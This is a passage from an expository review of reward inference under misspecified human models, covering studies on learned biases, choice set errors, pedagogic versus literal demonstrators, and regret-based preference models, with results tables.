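An analyst who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people in gridworlds. Behaviour alone isn't enough to tell a bias from a reward, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

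Shah and colleagues model the person's planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards in 7,000 tasks are known, they train the network on those tasks until it reproduces the person's behaviour, then hold it fixed and adjust the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until its output matches the behaviour there. When no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

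The experiments covered 12 kinds of people: an optimal one, five with biases such as myopia or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. The table gives the true reward that an agent earns by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Planner used for inference | Average over 12 people | Optimal person | Optimal person with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
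| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learns the bias from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learns the bias from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact calculation, assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Among the networks, learning the bias worked best on average. But for the optimal person, an exact calculation gave 98.1%, about ten percentage points more than any network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy reduces performance more than learning the bias improves it.

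Their results also show that the biases did little harm in these gridworlds, and far less than unmodelled noise did. The exact calculation ignored bias but still earned between 87.5% and 98.9% for the five biased people without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that the network that assumes optimality did similarly well because a person who eventually reaches the best square shows the analyst where it is, however odd the route.

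### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) introduces errors about which options a person had with the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper packet next to it. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

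In one set of experiments, a simulated person picked the best available route through a gridworld with lava, and a robot inferred the reward by assuming the person had chosen from a different list of routes. The experiments measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual options. There were 24 trials for each kind of error.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best route on both lists | Best route only on the robot's list |
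|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.04 | impossible |
| Longer | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Partly different | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often chose equally good routes despite the mistake. The errors in the middle column also did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that symmetry explains this for the first two. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists reverses the sign of the regret, so gains and losses cancel on average, though a single error can still do a lot of harm.

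The worst case arises when the person has only bad options. Suppose both available routes are long and cross a lot of lava, and the person takes the slightly better one. If the other routes on the robot's list are all shorter and cross less lava, the robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks. The largest regret was 24.7. Such extreme cases account for much of the average regret of 2.06, which has a standard error of about 1.3. The experiment therefore shows that very large regret is possible but does not estimate its frequency well.

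Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to give the robot a long list of options the person might have considered. Their one test with a realistic bias shows the risk in this. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. With this longer list, the regret was 0.67.

### People who try to teach

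People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere may take the grass or the pavement. A person who wants to teach the robot will always take the grass. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first person literal and the second pedagogic, and ask whether it is safer for the robot to assume that a person is literal or pedagogic.

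They prove that treating a teacher as literal is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the robots that assume each. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does.

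To test this, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through gridworlds with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's score would earn them a bonus.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward slightly more often than the pedagogic robot, though this difference was not significant. One reason is that 30% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the literal model. In simulations, this mixture cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. This explains only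 part of the result, so the participants must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

### Better predictions, worse rewards

Analysts often choose the behavioural model that best predicts what people do. Milli and Dragan tested this approach by giving the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture fitted the teachers' behaviour much better than either model alone, but it did not improve the robot's accuracy.

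They also give an example, with two possible rewards and nine demonstrations, in which the better predictor infers rewards less well. It gives the demonstrations four times the likelihood that the other model does, but it gives the true rewards a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. This result depends on a wrong prior, which treats the two rewards as equally likely although one of them produced six of the nine demonstrations. With a prior of two thirds and one third, the better predictor also infers the rewards better, giving the true rewards a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.128 for the other model.

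Shah and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that a model can predict behavior better while inferring worse rewards. When they skipped the step of training the network to imitate an optimal agent, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves in new gridworlds, compared with 64% when they included the step. But planning with the inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward without the step, compared with 88.5% with it. Without the step, nothing prevents the network from learning a planner that reverses its reward.

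Long-term plans make the problem worse. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal will fit the behavior less well if small errors about the plan make it mispredict more than one day.

### Judging decisions by their regret

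Analysts usually assume that judges comparing short segments of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it scrapes the wall and escapes. The first clip has the higher reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

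Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how much its actions cost compared with the best possible ones. If actions have certain outcomes, this is

regret = V*(start) − [total reward + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from then on. They collected human preferences in a gridworld and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. The rewards they inferred with the regret model also led to better policies.

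Many analysts have therefore probably fitted the wrong model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if judges choose by regret and the analyst assumes they choose by total reward, the fitted "reward" is really the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. An agent that maximises it can get at most zero in total, which it does by always taking the best action, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward.

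The advantage differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, with V* as the potential, and by S′-redistribution. At the true discount factor, it therefore ranks all policies correctly in the original environment, but it can rank them incorrectly in a new one. For the student with the exam, the advantage is 0 for studying and −0.35 for watching the film. If the university cancels the exam, the student will watch the film, but an agent that maximises the old advantage will still study.

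Estimation errors can also keep an agent from finishing its task. If the two segments in each comparison are equally long, the comparisons do not determine the level of the scores, as in any Bradley–Terry fit, so the fit might give the best actions a score of 0.1 instead of 0. In a task with no discounting or time limit, an agent can then earn more by looping than by finishing. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest score in each state, which avoids this problem and requires no further planning.

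They argue that chatbot developers already do something similar. Developers often fit a reward to judgments about multi-turn conversations, then train the model as if each response ended the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the fitted function is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage.

### When the decision survived

In most cases where the error was harmless, the person's behaviour still pointed to the best option. Shah and colleagues' biased walkers usually reached the best square, and judges who choose by regret favour the best actions. In the harmful cases, the person's behaviour pointed to a worse option. Alice put off the work she cared about, the shopper overlooked the better peanuts, and myopic people settled for the nearest reward. This pattern agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a Boltzmann fit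 gives the right optimal policies if the person takes the best actions most often.

Noise in Shah and colleagues' experiments is an exception. The noisy person still took the best action most often, but the analyst who assumed optimality recovered less than 10% of the possible reward. A likely reason is that assuming optimality makes mistakes very improbable, so the fit changes the reward to explain them.

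The results on myopia seem to conflict. Treating it as Boltzmann noise badly damaged inference in Chan and colleagues' experiments, but Shah and colleagues' agent still earned 77% of the maximum reward. The studies used different environments and measures. One measure, log loss, heavily penalises confidence in a wrong reward, even if that reward leads to the right decision.

It is uncertain how closely the simulated biases resemble human ones. The Lunar Lander players misjudged the game's physics, much as some of the simulated pilots did. But most simulated people have one bias of fixed strength, while real people have several, which Shah and colleagues expect to vary from task to task. The results with the would-be teachers are a reason for caution, because the pedagogic model failed to improve the inference even though earlier researchers had matched its parameters to human demonstrations.

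In the studies with human participants, the experimenters also avoided the problem of an unknown reward by assigning a goal, such as a landing pad or a score. They know what the participants want only if the participants adopt that goal. Assigning a goal also leaves out cases like Alice's, where the analyst has to work out whether the person cares about the task at all.
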